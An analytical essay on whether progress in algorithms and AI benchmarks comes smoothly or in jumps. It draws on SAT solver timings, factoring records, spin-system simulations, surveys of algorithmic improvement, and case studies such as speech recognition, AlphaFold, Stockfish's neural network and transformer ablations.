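Older data show how abrupt progress on a single problem can be. The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva collected these solving times, in seconds:

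| Year | ssa2670-136 | bf1355-638 | dubois100 | 2dlx__bug005 | c6288 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 40.66 | 1,805 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 0.11 | 11.85 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |
| 1998 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.08 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |
| 2001 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.9 | over 3,000 |

The problem bf1355-638 became about 16,000 times faster to solve in two years. It is unclear what hardware Marques-Silva used, but no two years of hardware progress come close to that factor. He picked the problems to illustrate fast progress, so they are weak evidence about the typical case. Different problems jumped in different years, which is one reason an average over many problems looks smooth. Several of these jumps cannot be measured in years of earlier progress, because when the earlier solver ran out of time, there is no earlier rate of progress to compare with.

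In a second set of times, listed by solver, the 1994 solver Posit took 311 seconds on the formula bf1355-638, and the 1996 solver Grasp took 0.02 seconds. Earlier solvers guessed a value for one variable, worked out the consequences, and backed up when they reached a contradiction. Grasp introduced what researchers now call conflict-driven clause learning. After each contradiction, the solver adds a condition to the formula so that it doesn't repeat the same combination of guesses.

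### Old and new solvers on old and new machines

*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared old solvers on new hardware with new solvers on old hardware. It used three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. The old hardware was a Pentium III computer from 1999, and the new hardware was a Xeon server from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number solved.

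| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old machine did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. The two groups of three solvers tied at 124 problems when each group got credit for every problem that at least one of its solvers could handle. The researchers concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

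Most of the progress came from combining new software with new hardware, as with AlphaGo and its graphics processors. Just over half of the total gain of 138 problems appears only when both have changed. The software's share therefore depends on the order of the changes: it adds 41 problems (30 percent of the gain) if it changes first, and 111 (80 percent) if the hardware does.

Programmers had also adapted the new solvers to new machines. MapleSat19, the winner of the 2019 SAT Race, solved 195 problems on the 2019 server but only 77 on the Pentium, 29 fewer than the older solver Glucose. Fichte and his co-authors suspected that MapleSat19's data structures and tuning suited modern hardware, but warned that other problems or solvers might give a different result.

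The comparison also included solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, which give a cleaner test of clause learning because he wrote them in one uniform style without hardware tricks. His backtracking solver solved 6 problems on the 1999 machine and 4 on the 2019 machine, while his clause-learning solver solved 31 and 98. Better hardware did not help plain backtracking on these problems, although it solved 45 when another program simplified the formulas first.

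The later gains were uneven too. On the 2019 server, the best solver from 2003 solved 93 problems, MiniSat from 2008 solved 178, and MapleSat19 solved 195. The gain was 85 problems over the first five years and 17 over the next eleven. Some of this slowdown occurred because no solver could solve more than 200 problems. The problems also came from competitions held around 2009 to 2012, so they may suit solvers of that period especially well.

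For *The SAT Museum* (2023), Biere, Fleury and colleagues collected competition winners from 1992 to 2022, repaired the old code, and ran all the solvers on the same hardware from 2016. To avoid relying on a single set of problems, they used six, from the competitions of 2002, 2011 and every year from 2019 to 2022. Newer solvers did better on all six, with minor exceptions. Most years brought slow improvement, but every three to five years performance jumped.

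One jump came around 2005, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching. MiniSat entered that year's competition both alone and combined with the simplifier SatELite, and the combination won by a big margin. Both entries used the same search program, so the improvement is credited to the simplification. Another jump came in 2016 on older problems but in 2019 on the newest ones. Biere and colleagues attribute it to several techniques that solvers adopted over those years.

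Regular jumps are hard to call discontinuities. A jump that comes every four years and delivers most of the progress in that time can be worth at most about four years of progress at the long-run rate. Measured against the slow years just before it, the same jump could look many times larger. This may be why experts disagree about the same field. Two well-known SAT researchers, Karem Sakallah and Marques-Silva, have said that SAT solving had no major breakthrough in close to two decades, and Biere and his co-authors wrote partly to refute them.

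Biere and his three co-authors all compete in or help run the competition, and they acknowledge that the result serves their interests. Developers also test new solvers on past problems, which gives those solvers an advantage on older problem sets. That advantage is unlikely to explain the whole result, because developers wrote the solvers for the 2022 competition before anyone had seen its problems.

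### Solvers improved by AI systems

Since 2025, language models have helped write some of the best solvers. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) lists AE-Kissat-MAB, whose developers used language models to optimize an existing solver, as the winner of the main track. It solved 327 of 400 problems, against 321 for the runner-up. The competition ranks solvers by PAR-2, the average solving time counting each failure as twice the time limit. On satisfiable formulas, AE-Kissat-MAB scored 716 seconds, about half of the runner-up's 1,397. It was not among the top three on unsatisfiable formulas, so its large lead in one category became only a small lead overall.

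In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents rewrite whole solvers. The agents started from five 2024 solvers and made 70 rounds of changes, with results on the 2024 competition problems as their only feedback. In the researchers' own runs on the 2025 problems, the three best resulting solvers solved 344 to 347, while AE-Kissat-MAB solved 334 on the same machines.

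The solvers improved gradually over those 70 rounds, though someone who saw only the first and last would see one large jump. Yu and colleagues saw fast gains in the first five to ten rounds, partly because the agents combined strengths of the different starting solvers, and then diminishing returns. The agents needed about 50 rounds to pass the 2025 winner on the 2024 problems.

The biggest gains come from specializing in a narrow class of problems, where even changing a solver's settings can help a great deal. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) reports that tuning the solver Kissat for one family of formulas improved its score from 2,230 to 487, where lower is better.

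Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, took this much further. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write a separate solver from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37 per solver. They gave the agent 80 percent of the formulas in each family for training and tested its solver on the rest. They compared each solver with whichever of the last four competition winners had done best on that family's training formulas.

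The specialized solvers improved the PAR-2 score by a geometric mean of 12 times, or 5 times including the time to check the answers. Without checking time, they were faster on 64 percent of families and more than a thousand times faster on 17 percent. On one family, including checking time turned a 917-fold gain into a loss, because the solver quickly produced proofs that took very long to verify.

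A 12-fold speedup would take 11.5 years at the 19 percent a year that Grace measured from 2007 to 2011, and a 5-fold speedup would take 7.5 years. The comparison is rough because the rate is old and PAR-2 includes penalties for failures. A collection of 189 specialized solvers is also a different product from a general solver, so it does not belong in the same record series.

Green and colleagues found no new algorithms behind these gains. The agent chose known techniques from the literature and matched them to the structure of each family. For example, one solver detects formulas that describe rooks on a chessboard and immediately shows that there are more rooks than rows to hold them. A general solver works only from the encoded formula and has to search.

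The researchers also built a general solver from more than a hundred prototypes. They report that it won the "SAT track" of the 2026 competition, apparently the ranking for satisfiable formulas. Another program, satsuma-iter+kissat, won the main track overall, solving 276 problems according to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026). The total was 327 the year before, but the organizers change the problems every year, so the totals do not form a record series.

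### Factoring records and the two sieves

The largest number that anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to more than 200 around 2010, or about 5.5 digits a year by Grace's estimate. She could not tell how much of this growth came from better methods and how much from hardware, because the records had no time limit and the processor time used to set them rose about ten-thousand-fold after 1990. She would have preferred data on how many digits people could factor in a fixed time.

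Two methods dominate the later part of the series. Both look for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number. A small example is 91 = 10² − 3², which gives (10 − 3) × (10 + 3), or 7 × 13. To build such squares, the quadratic sieve searches for values that split entirely into small primes. The number field sieve does more complicated algebra so that it can work with smaller values, which are more likely to split that way. The standard estimates of the number of operations needed to factor N are

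quadratic sieve: exp(√(ln N × ln ln N))

number field sieve: exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The power of one third makes the second formula grow more slowly, but the constant 1.92 makes it larger at first.

| Digits in the number | Operations for the number field sieve, relative to the quadratic sieve |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 times as many |
| 124 | about equal |
| 150 | a third as many |
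| 200 | a thirtieth as many |

The formulas leave out factors that change slowly with N, so the real crossover may not be at 124 digits. Wherever it is, the new method has no advantage at that point, so a team that switches there sets about the same record as it would have with the old method. In 1994 a team factored a 129-digit number with the quadratic sieve, and two years later another team raised the record to 130 digits with the number field sieve.

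After the crossover, adding digits takes less extra work. Near 130 digits, ten more digits multiply the work by 6.3 with the quadratic sieve and by 4.0 with the number field sieve. If the computing power used for records grows tenfold every five years, which matches the growth in Grace's data, the record rises by about 2.5 digits a year with the old method and 3.3 with the new one. The new method therefore speeds up progress by a third but causes no jump.

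Even that change can be hard to see. Factoring teams reached 250 digits in 2020, an average gain of five digits a year since 1996, which is close to the long-run rate. The record would presumably have grown more slowly without the new method, but the chart cannot show that.

If everyone had used the quadratic sieve until it reached 150 digits, the same computing power could by then have factored numbers of about 159 digits with the number field sieve. Switching at that point would have added nine digits at once, or about three and a half years of progress at the old rate. The size of a jump can therefore depend on how long people wait to use a method as well as on how good the method is.

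### Physics simulation

Grace's evidence on physics is the thinnest of the three. It comes from a 2004 report, *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation*, which argued for supporting such simulations. One chart shows the effective speed of fusion simulations. Better methods and better hardware seem to have contributed about equally, and both grew exponentially, but the report gives little explanation of the chart.

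The report also describes simulations of spin systems, simple models of magnets in which each atom points up or down. Between 1970 and 1995, faster computers made these simulations about a thousand times faster, and better theory and algorithms made them another ten million times faster. On average, better methods nearly doubled the speed each year, while better hardware increased it by about 32 percent a year. Measured as growth rates, the gain from methods was more than twice the gain from hardware, well above Grace's range of 50 to 100 percent.

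A total improvement of ten million times over 25 years could have come from a few large jumps or many small steps. At least one of the advances was a new approach, which Robert Swendsen and Jian-Sheng Wang found in 1987. Their method flips whole clusters of spins at once, while older programs flipped them one at a time. The benefit is greatest near the temperature at which a material becomes magnetic, so the size of the jump depends on which temperature the researcher simulates.

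### Counting improvements on paper

Physicists and programmers tend to retell the most impressive cases of algorithmic progress. One is a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of about 43,000. Sherry and Thompson, in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, went through 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to find out how typical such cases are. They grouped algorithms into 128 families, each solving one problem, such as sorting a list.

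They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the worst-case number of operations as a function of the size of the input, which computer scientists call its asymptotic complexity. Going from n² operations to n, for instance, counts as an improvement. Going from 4n to 2n doesn't. The results fall into three groups:

- Just under half of the families improved little or not at all.
- About 13 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, typically because someone replaced a method whose cost grew exponentially.
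- The remaining two fifths lie in between.

The published version, *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), gives nearly the same split, with 14 percent in the fastest group.

Algorithms improved faster for larger problems. For inputs of a thousand items, 17 percent of algorithm families improved faster than hardware, compared with 30 percent for a million items and 45 percent for a billion. The median family improved by 6, 15 and 28 percent a year at these three sizes.

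Sherry and Thompson contrast smooth progress in hardware with large but infrequent improvements in algorithms. For example, a single new algorithm for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum cut the work a million-fold for a list of a million numbers. Few of these improvements can be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate, however, because AI Impacts' formula requires two earlier records, and the average family of algorithms for the same task has only 2.4 records, including its first algorithm.

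Their results look very different from Grace's smooth curves, and much of the difference comes from what each measured. An asymptotic count can only stay level or step upward. It leaves out gains from better memory use and tighter code, which accumulate between the steps. *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* describes a biochemical simulation that became about a hundred times faster when its author rewrote it in a faster programming language without changing the underlying algorithm.

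The count also applies one problem size to every date. A method that needs n × log₂ n operations instead of n² saves a factor of 100 on a thousand items and 50,000 on a million. An analyst who assumes a million items therefore records a 50,000-fold jump in the year of publication. The method's first users may have had only a thousand items and gained most of the benefit gradually as their data grew. The switch between factoring methods was gradual for the same reason.

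*True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* partly disagrees. It claims that asymptotic improvements are in practice either useless or very large, often a factor of a thousand or more. It gives several examples from widely used software, in which someone replaced careless code long after a better method was available. This delay resembles the late switch in factoring, and is less likely in a field where many teams compete for the record.

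Some algorithmic improvements exist only on paper. Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation of a 1990 matrix multiplication method or its successors, because these methods have enormous constant factors in their step counts. This seems to be an exception. For 62 percent of the algorithm families, the researchers could calculate the full number of steps for the first and last algorithms, and including constant factors barely changed the size of the improvement.

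Worst cases can be very different from the problems people want to solve. Clause learning helped turn SAT solving into a practical tool that can handle some formulas with millions of variables. But clause learning still takes exponentially many steps on some formulas, so a count of worst-case operations would show little or no improvement from it.

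## Which jumps followed a method imported from another field

No published catalog seems to record, for each jump in AI performance, whether the winning method had already succeeded in another field. The closest substitute is Constantin's 2017 survey, which covers the narrower question of which fields saw deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, raise performance above the earlier trend. Researchers carried deep learning from one field to another within a few years, so most fields imported it in some way.

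### Constantin's count

Her answer differs by field.

| Field | Above the earlier trend? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Yes | ImageNet errors fell sharply in 2012 |
| Speech recognition | Yes | Error rates on conversations had leveled off before 2011 |
| Strategy games | No | Chess records came from conventional search, and AlphaGo had much more hardware than its rivals |
| Language tasks | No | Neural networks did not clearly beat other methods at answering questions or recognizing paraphrases |
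| Machine translation | Unclear | People preferred neural translations, but automatic scores showed no clear gain |
| Arcade games | Unclear | There were no scores from before deep learning |

Deep learning went on to do well on symbolic tasks too, although Constantin had speculated that it might suit images and sound better than symbols. AlphaZero overtook the best conventional chess programs within a year, and neural language models later set most of the records on language tasks.

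Constantin named four jumps: question answering in about 2006, chess in 2008, speech recognition in 2011 and image recognition in 2012. Only the speech and image jumps coincided with deep learning. Four jumps are too few to estimate how often a new method lies behind a jump, since even a random sample of four would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 7 to 93 percent. Her sample was not random, because she used the series she could find. She also judged the jumps by eye and did not convert them into years of progress, so another reader of the same charts might add AlphaGo or drop question answering. She was not sure that the speech and image jumps exceeded what extra processing power would have delivered.

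The question-answering jump is the weakest of the four. Her chart probably used the scores in *Question Answering (State of the art)*, a page kept by the Association for Computational Linguistics. Programs receive a question and a set of sentences, and must rank the sentences that contain the answer above the rest. On the main measure, where 1 is perfect, a 2004 method scored 0.419, a 2005 method 0.427 and a 2007 method 0.603. By AI Impacts' linear formula, the 2007 result came 20 years early. On a second measure in the same table, based only on the position of the first correct sentence, the same program was three years early.

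Neither number means much, because there was no earlier trend when the jump supposedly happened. Mengqiu Wang and two colleagues introduced the dataset in a 2007 paper, which reported both their record score and the two older scores, from rival methods they had tested themselves.

Constantin's count of deep learning also differs from a count of imported methods. Wang's program used a quasi-synchronous grammar, which matches the grammatical structure of a question to that of a possible answer. Other researchers had proposed this kind of grammar for machine translation a year earlier, so the method was borrowed, although it had hardly been proven there. AlexNet used convolutional networks, which were already among the best programs for reading handwritten digits in 1998, so its main technique came from a smaller problem in the same field. Someone counting imports might therefore include question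 answering, exclude images and still get two out of four.

A list of jumps also leaves out imported methods that barely changed the record. When researchers first applied deep learning to Wang's dataset in 2014, the record rose from 0.709 to 0.711. The larger gain came in 2020, when a program built on RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on large amounts of general text, raised the record from 0.852 to 0.950. That was almost four years earlier than expected from the average rate of progress since 2007. On a cleaned version of the same test, though, such models advanced in two steps, from 0.868 to 0.914 and then to 0.943.

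The share of jumps that followed an imported method doesn't measure how often imported methods produce jumps. Estimating that would require a list of attempts to import methods, including failures, which researchers rarely publish.

### Five tests for attribution

To establish that a jump followed an imported method, a researcher needs only the dates of the method's successes in each field. To establish that the method caused the jump, the researcher also has to estimate what the record would have been without it. Five tests help:

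1. **Earlier success:** the method had already worked well on a problem in another field.
2. **Same contest:** entries that used the method beat entries that did not, on the same test and at about the same time.
3. **Equal resources:** the gain survives when both methods get the same data and computing power.
4. **Removal:** performance falls back when someone takes the method out and leaves the rest of the system alone.
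5. **Same team and budget:** no new group or large increase in spending arrived together with the method.

Checking whether a method had already succeeded in another field separates imports from inventions, but it doesn't show what caused a jump. Comparing entries in the same contest rules out an easier test or a general improvement in the field as the cause. This comparison works best during the short period when old and new methods compete. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short blog post based on charts of benchmark results, notes that only one or two entries used deep learning in 2012, before most teams switched. After such a switch, nearly any jump will come after the adoption of deep learning, whatever its cause, and no group using older methods is left for comparison.

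Removal experiments come closest to measuring a cause, but they can mislead when methods interact. Removing either of two techniques that do the same job may change nothing. When a system needs two components together, as AlphaGo needed its method and its hardware, adding up the effects of removing each one counts the same gain twice.

### Speech recognition in 2011

Around 2010, most speech recognizers combined a hidden Markov model, which modeled the likely sequence of sounds, with Gaussian mixtures, sums of bell curves that estimated how well each snippet of audio matched each possible sound. Researchers at Microsoft replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network. In *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, Seide, Li and Yu (2011) tested the new system on Switchboard, a benchmark of recorded telephone calls. It got 18.5 percent of words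 wrong, compared with 27.4 percent for a conventional system.

Only part of this method came from outside speech recognition. Speech researchers had tried neural networks since the 1980s, but they set them aside when better training put the conventional models ahead, as Chang (2011) explains in *Speech Recognition Leaps Forward*. The imported part was a way to train networks with many layers, using a pre-training stage that first sets the connections one layer at a time from unlabeled data. Interest in deep networks revived after pre-training worked on deep autoencoders, which compress data and then reconstruct it, according to *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for LVSR* (Dahl et al., 2011). George Dahl knew these techniques from the University of Toronto and brought them to Microsoft as an intern in June 2010.

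Earlier deep networks for speech had recognized roughly 30 phonemes. The Microsoft team added its own idea, proposed by Dong Yu, of having the network instead recognize senones, the thousands of shorter sound fragments that the best conventional systems already used. Many people had assumed that a network could not handle so many categories. The new combination made 16 percent fewer errors than a conventional system on spoken web searches and 33 percent fewer on Switchboard.

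There is good evidence that deep networks caused this gain. Both systems were trained on the same roughly 300 hours of speech and evaluated on the same test. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues reported a year later that a conventional system needed about 2,000 hours to reach 18.6 percent. Other groups soon had the same success. By 2015, several could easily reach 12 to 14 percent with fairly simple systems, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015).

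The two systems used different amounts of computing power. Training took about 20 days on graphics processors, and one of the networks had more than 66 million connections, the most in speech recognition at the time. It isn't clear that a conventional system could have made good use of that much computing, and the same uncertainty applies to AlphaGo and its graphics processors.

Pre-training, the part with the clearest outside origin, seems to have mattered less than the team first believed. Speech researchers later found that it made little difference when they had plenty of transcribed speech. The other ingredients were a large network, the senones and enough computing power to train them together. In *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2013), Frank Seide called the result arguably the largest gain from a single technology in speech recognition,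 but he described that technology as a combination of older neural-network hybrids, traditional senone modeling and deep learning.

It is less certain that the record jumped. A system using Gaussian mixtures won a 2004 government evaluation with an error rate of 15.2 percent, lower than the 18.5 percent of 2011, though the test recordings differed. The 2004 winner was far more elaborate than the two simple systems Seide's team compared, which processed each call once and did not adapt to the speaker. The 33 percent gain is therefore relative to a similar conventional system, not the best earlier result.

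In IBM's account, the error rate fell from 43 percent in 1995 to 15.2 percent in 2004, a rough trend of about 11 percent a year. At that rate, the improvement from 27.4 to 18.5 percent equals 3.4 years of progress, which is close to the estimates for AlexNet. But IBM's record of 8.0 percent in 2015 came more than five years later than this trend predicts. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) explains the delay by a plateau in the mid-2000s, when error rates stayed around 15 percent. Deep learning ended the plateau. Under AI Impacts' rules, however, progress that only catches up with an old trend is not a discontinuity. If the trend starts at the plateau instead, the earlier rate of progress is close to zero, so the jump can equal almost any number of years.

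### AlphaFold in 2018 and 2020

CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, is a protein chemistry contest with a cleaner record. Every two years, its organizers give teams the amino acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. The main score, from 0 to 100, reflects how much of the predicted structure lies close to its true position. The hardest proteins have no known relative whose shape a team could use as a template.

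From 2006 to 2016, the winners' scores on the hardest proteins in CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, were roughly 40 or below. DeepMind first entered in 2018 with AlphaFold, which had a median score of 58.9 on the hardest proteins, while the next team reached 52.5. In 2020, a redesigned AlphaFold scored 87.0 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 on all of them.

Contest rounds are a natural unit here, and the size of the 2020 jump depends on the trend, as usual:

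| Earlier trend on the hardest proteins | Points per round | How early the 2020 result came |
|---|---|---|
| Best score, 2016 to 2018 | 19 | half a round, or one year |
| Best score without AlphaFold, 2016 to 2018 | 12.5 | 1.2 rounds, or two and a half years |
| Best score, 2006 to 2018, starting from 40 | 3 | about 8 rounds, or 16 years |

These values are rough because the proteins change from round to round and the figure of 40 is approximate. The 2020 result would exceed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold if measured against the long trend. Using either of the two shorter trends means assuming that the faster progress of 2018 would continue.

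Both results clearly followed the import of a method from another field. In 2018, DeepMind's AlphaFold used a deep convolutional network, a type developed for images, to predict the distance between each pair of amino acids in a protein. These distances form a grid much like the pixels of a picture. Academic groups had already used such networks to predict which amino acids touch each other, and the teams just behind AlphaFold also used deep learning. The imported method therefore helps explain why the whole field improved between 2016 and 2018, but not why AlphaFold led the runner-up by 6.4 points, which equals half a round of progress at the rivals' rate.

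The 2020 version relied on attention, a technique that selects which parts of a network's input to combine and that had transformed machine translation a few years earlier. DeepMind adapted it heavily to the geometry of proteins. When its researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that many contributed to the accuracy but none alone accounted for the jump.

AlphaFold does worst on the test of team and budget, because DeepMind was new to the contest in 2018 and had more money and engineers than a typical academic group. Training the 2020 version took about a week and a half on 128 cores of Google's specialized processors. The protein structures it learned from were mostly public, so its rivals had access to similar data. In 2021 a group at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold's accuracy with far less computing power. This suggests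 the design mattered more than the budget, although the group already knew the outline of DeepMind's approach and that it worked.

### A chess evaluation taken from shogi

Stockfish, a free chess program maintained by volunteers, is the cleanest test case. Until 2020 it evaluated positions with rules written and tuned by hand, such as values for pieces and penalties for an exposed king. In August 2020 the developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. Yu Nasu had invented this type of network in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, and it had become popular among the strongest shogi programs.

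The network is fast enough for an ordinary processor because a move changes only a few pieces, so the program can keep the results of the large first layer and update only the parts that the move affects. Stockfish still searched fewer positions per second than before, but it evaluated them more accurately. In tens of thousands of test games on identical hardware, the new version was about 90 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of 63 percent against the old one.

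The removal test took almost no effort here because users could switch the network off in the program's settings. Both versions used the same search method, computer and thinking time, and came from the same community of volunteers. Only their training differed, because the network had learned from huge numbers of positions that a chess program had already scored.

The jump was small, at 90 points. The Swedish records rose by about 35 points a year on the same machine from 1995 to 2007, so the jump equals about two and a half years of software progress. That may be an overestimate, because games between two closely related programs tend to exaggerate the difference in strength.

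Some people would also hesitate to call shogi another field. Shogi programs had borrowed search code from Stockfish, which made it easy to move the network into Stockfish. AlphaZero and its imitators had already shown in chess that learned evaluations could beat handwritten ones, so Stockfish's import from shogi was a specific design that needed little computation and worked with its existing search. The evidence is probably so clear because the two games are similar enough that the developers could change one part and keep everything else. DeepMind had to rebuild its whole system to apply attention to proteins, so nobody can say how much of the jump came from attention alone.

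### Who improves the records

In many other cases, new teams and budgets can make it hard to tell what caused a jump, so it matters who usually improves a record. For their 25 benchmarks, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues grouped researchers into communities based on shared work and institutions, then compared the communities' results. Communities that kept competing or spanned several institutions were more likely to improve the record. So were hybrid communities, which include both universities and companies, according to *AI research* (2021), a summary by the European Commission's research center. Communities that included a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook were also more likely to succeed.

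These findings fit more than one explanation. Hybrid groups may be good at importing methods, since each partner knows techniques the other doesn't, or they may just have more computers, data and staff. Communities that persist submit more entries, so they have more chances to set a record even if each entry is no better than anyone else's. Records also improve much more often than they jump. The researchers warn that their results do not extend beyond the popular benchmarks they selected.

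Still, the findings make it harder to rule out team and budget as the cause of a jump. If well-equipped groups set a large share of the records, then new methods will often get their first strong results from a group that would have done well anyway. In the speech result, for example, a university student joined an established company laboratory. The findings also count against the idea that record-setters are usually outsiders who bring a method from another field, win once and leave.

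### Removing methods from language models

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran removal experiments on many language-model methods. They trained a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much computing each variant needed to predict text equally well. If a variant needs twice as much computing as the modern model, the newer component halves the computing required.

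Most components contributed less than that. Multiplying the separate factors gives a total improvement of 21.7-fold over an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. When the researchers made all the changes together, the improvement was only 7.9-fold. Removing methods one at a time can therefore overstate their combined effect by almost a factor of three.

The exception was the transformer, the network design built around attention. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 for machine translation, so its use in general language models counts as an import, at least from a neighboring field. Its advantage over the LSTM depends on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues fitted the curve

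loss above its minimum = A × C^(−α)

where C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants. They found that α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing power therefore nearly doubles the factor by which a transformer could do the job more cheaply.

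In the experiments, the transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. By extrapolation, it was about 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets and would be 352-fold at 2023 budgets, even for an early transformer. The total improvement at 2023 budgets is 3,360-fold, and the move to transformers accounts for 72 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from a better rule for dividing computing power between model size and the amount of training text.

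These large numbers are uncertain. The biggest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 estimate extends the curves to training runs many thousands of times larger. Making the gap between the two values of α 25 percent smaller or larger changes the total to 485 or 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at small scale. The older method may also have been poorly tuned. Careful tuning made a simple training procedure called stochastic gradient descent nearly as good as the newer Adam for transformers, after researchers had long believed it was much worse. A removal experiment overstates a method's value when the replacement is less well tuned.

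The gain attributed to a method can depend heavily on the size of the model tested. Removing the transformer from a small model reduces efficiency by a factor of 8, so a laboratory might regard the transformer as a solid improvement. In a large model, the reduction might be a factor of several hundred. A method can also succeed at a modest scale in one field and produce a jump in another only because the second field has more computing power. The gain may then arrive gradually as computing power grows, with no jump on the date of the import. Transformers with one later refinement became about 63 percent more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, purely because the models got bigger, but they became no more efficient when measured against ordinary transformers.

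The direction of cause is open to question too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past algorithmic progress mostly helped large models, but suggests that developers may have found such methods because they were scaling up. If computing budgets had stayed flat, researchers might have looked for methods that work well in small models. A removal experiment cannot test this because it doesn't show what people would have invented in place of the transformer.

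### Seven jumps compared

The table covers Constantin's four jumps, AlphaFold's two results and the Stockfish upgrade. Five of the seven followed a method from another field, if machine translation and shogi count as other fields and an unproven method counts as an import. This share is weak evidence about jumps in general, because AlphaFold and Stockfish were included as well-known examples of borrowing. The last column addresses whether the main method caused the gain, which is a harder question.

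| Jump | Main method | Earlier success | Other changes at the time | Evidence that the method caused the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, 2007 | Grammar matching questions to answers | Proposed for translation, but hardly proven | New dataset; the winners tested their own rivals | Weak |
| Chess, 2008 | New version of a chess program | None known outside chess | Faster computer | Good for the program, but no known import |
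| Speech, 2011 | Deep neural network | Pre-training had worked on autoencoders | Senones, graphics processors, a new expert | Strong for deep networks, weak for pre-training |
| Images, 2012 | Deep convolutional network | Handwritten digits, in the same field | Graphics processors | Strong, but doubtful as an import |
| Protein structure, 2018 | Convolutional network predicting distances | Image recognition | New, well-funded team | Moderate for the field's progress, weak for AlphaFold's lead |
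| Protein structure, 2020 | Network built around attention | Machine translation | Complete redesign, large computing budget | Strong for the whole design, weak for attention alone |
| Chess, 2020 | Small neural network for judging positions | Shogi | Training on positions scored in advance | Strong |

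## Benchmarks that had little serious effort before the jump

A task's record may rise slowly just because few people have worked on the task. The first well-funded team to try it can then beat the record by a wide margin, perhaps with methods that others could have used years earlier. The result looks like a breakthrough when measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. The method may also get too much credit if the team brought it from another field.

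Some people considered AlphaZero a discontinuity because one system could play several games. AI Impacts had not investigated the claim, but wrote that such a jump would make it expect more discontinuities in AI only if people had already put some effort into that metric.

### One invented series under three treatments

Suppose a benchmark tests whether programs can work out the year a photograph was taken. Two student projects try it, and then a company assigns a large team to it.

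| Year | Total effort so far | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 person-year | 10% |
| 4 | 2 person-years | 14% |
| 5 | 64 person-years | 54% |

Taken at face value, the series implies that the record had been rising by one point a year. At that rate, the company's 40-point gain would have taken 40 years, but it took one year and so came 39 years early.

Another researcher might exclude the series. AI Impacts requires a record to have two earlier results, but the two student projects satisfy that rule, so excluding this benchmark would take a stricter condition, such as at least five competing teams. AI Impacts also avoids metrics that almost nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and handles jumps from zero separately, since any first step from zero equals infinitely many years of earlier progress. Excluding such benchmarks prevents false alarms, but it also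 discards real advances on tasks that few people had thought worth trying.

The remaining option is to plot the score against total effort. The score rose by four points when total effort doubled between the two student projects. At that rate, the five doublings from 2 to 64 person-years would raise it from 14 to 34 percent. The company scored 54 percent, so effort explains half of the 40-point gain, and the other half is as much as five more doublings would add.

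This result assumes that each doubling of effort adds the same number of points. If each person-year added four points instead, the trend would predict an impossible score of 262 percent, and the company's score would be far below it. Constant gains per doubling are more plausible because people usually try the easiest ideas first, but two student projects cannot establish the shape of the curve.

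### Jumps in investment

Many of history's technological jumps arguably came from sudden increases in investment. The atomic bomb, for instance, was the product of a huge wartime program. On this view, performance kept its usual relationship to resources.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a disputed discontinuity in AI. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as Microsoft's Turing NLG, which had held the record for four months. The largest language models had grown about elevenfold in the year before that, so GPT-3 was roughly eight months ahead of the trend in size. But its ability to predict text was close to what OpenAI expected from earlier measurements of how performance improves with scale, so progress looks continuous when measured against resources. AlphaGo's progress might also look continuous by that measure, since it had a larger team and more hardware.

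The argument against excluding jumps that came from a sudden rise in effort is that forecasters need to know when a capability will arrive. A system that comes five years early leaves people just as unprepared whether the cause was a large budget or a new idea. Forecasters therefore also have to foresee rises in effort, and removing these jumps from the data makes the past look more predictable than it was.

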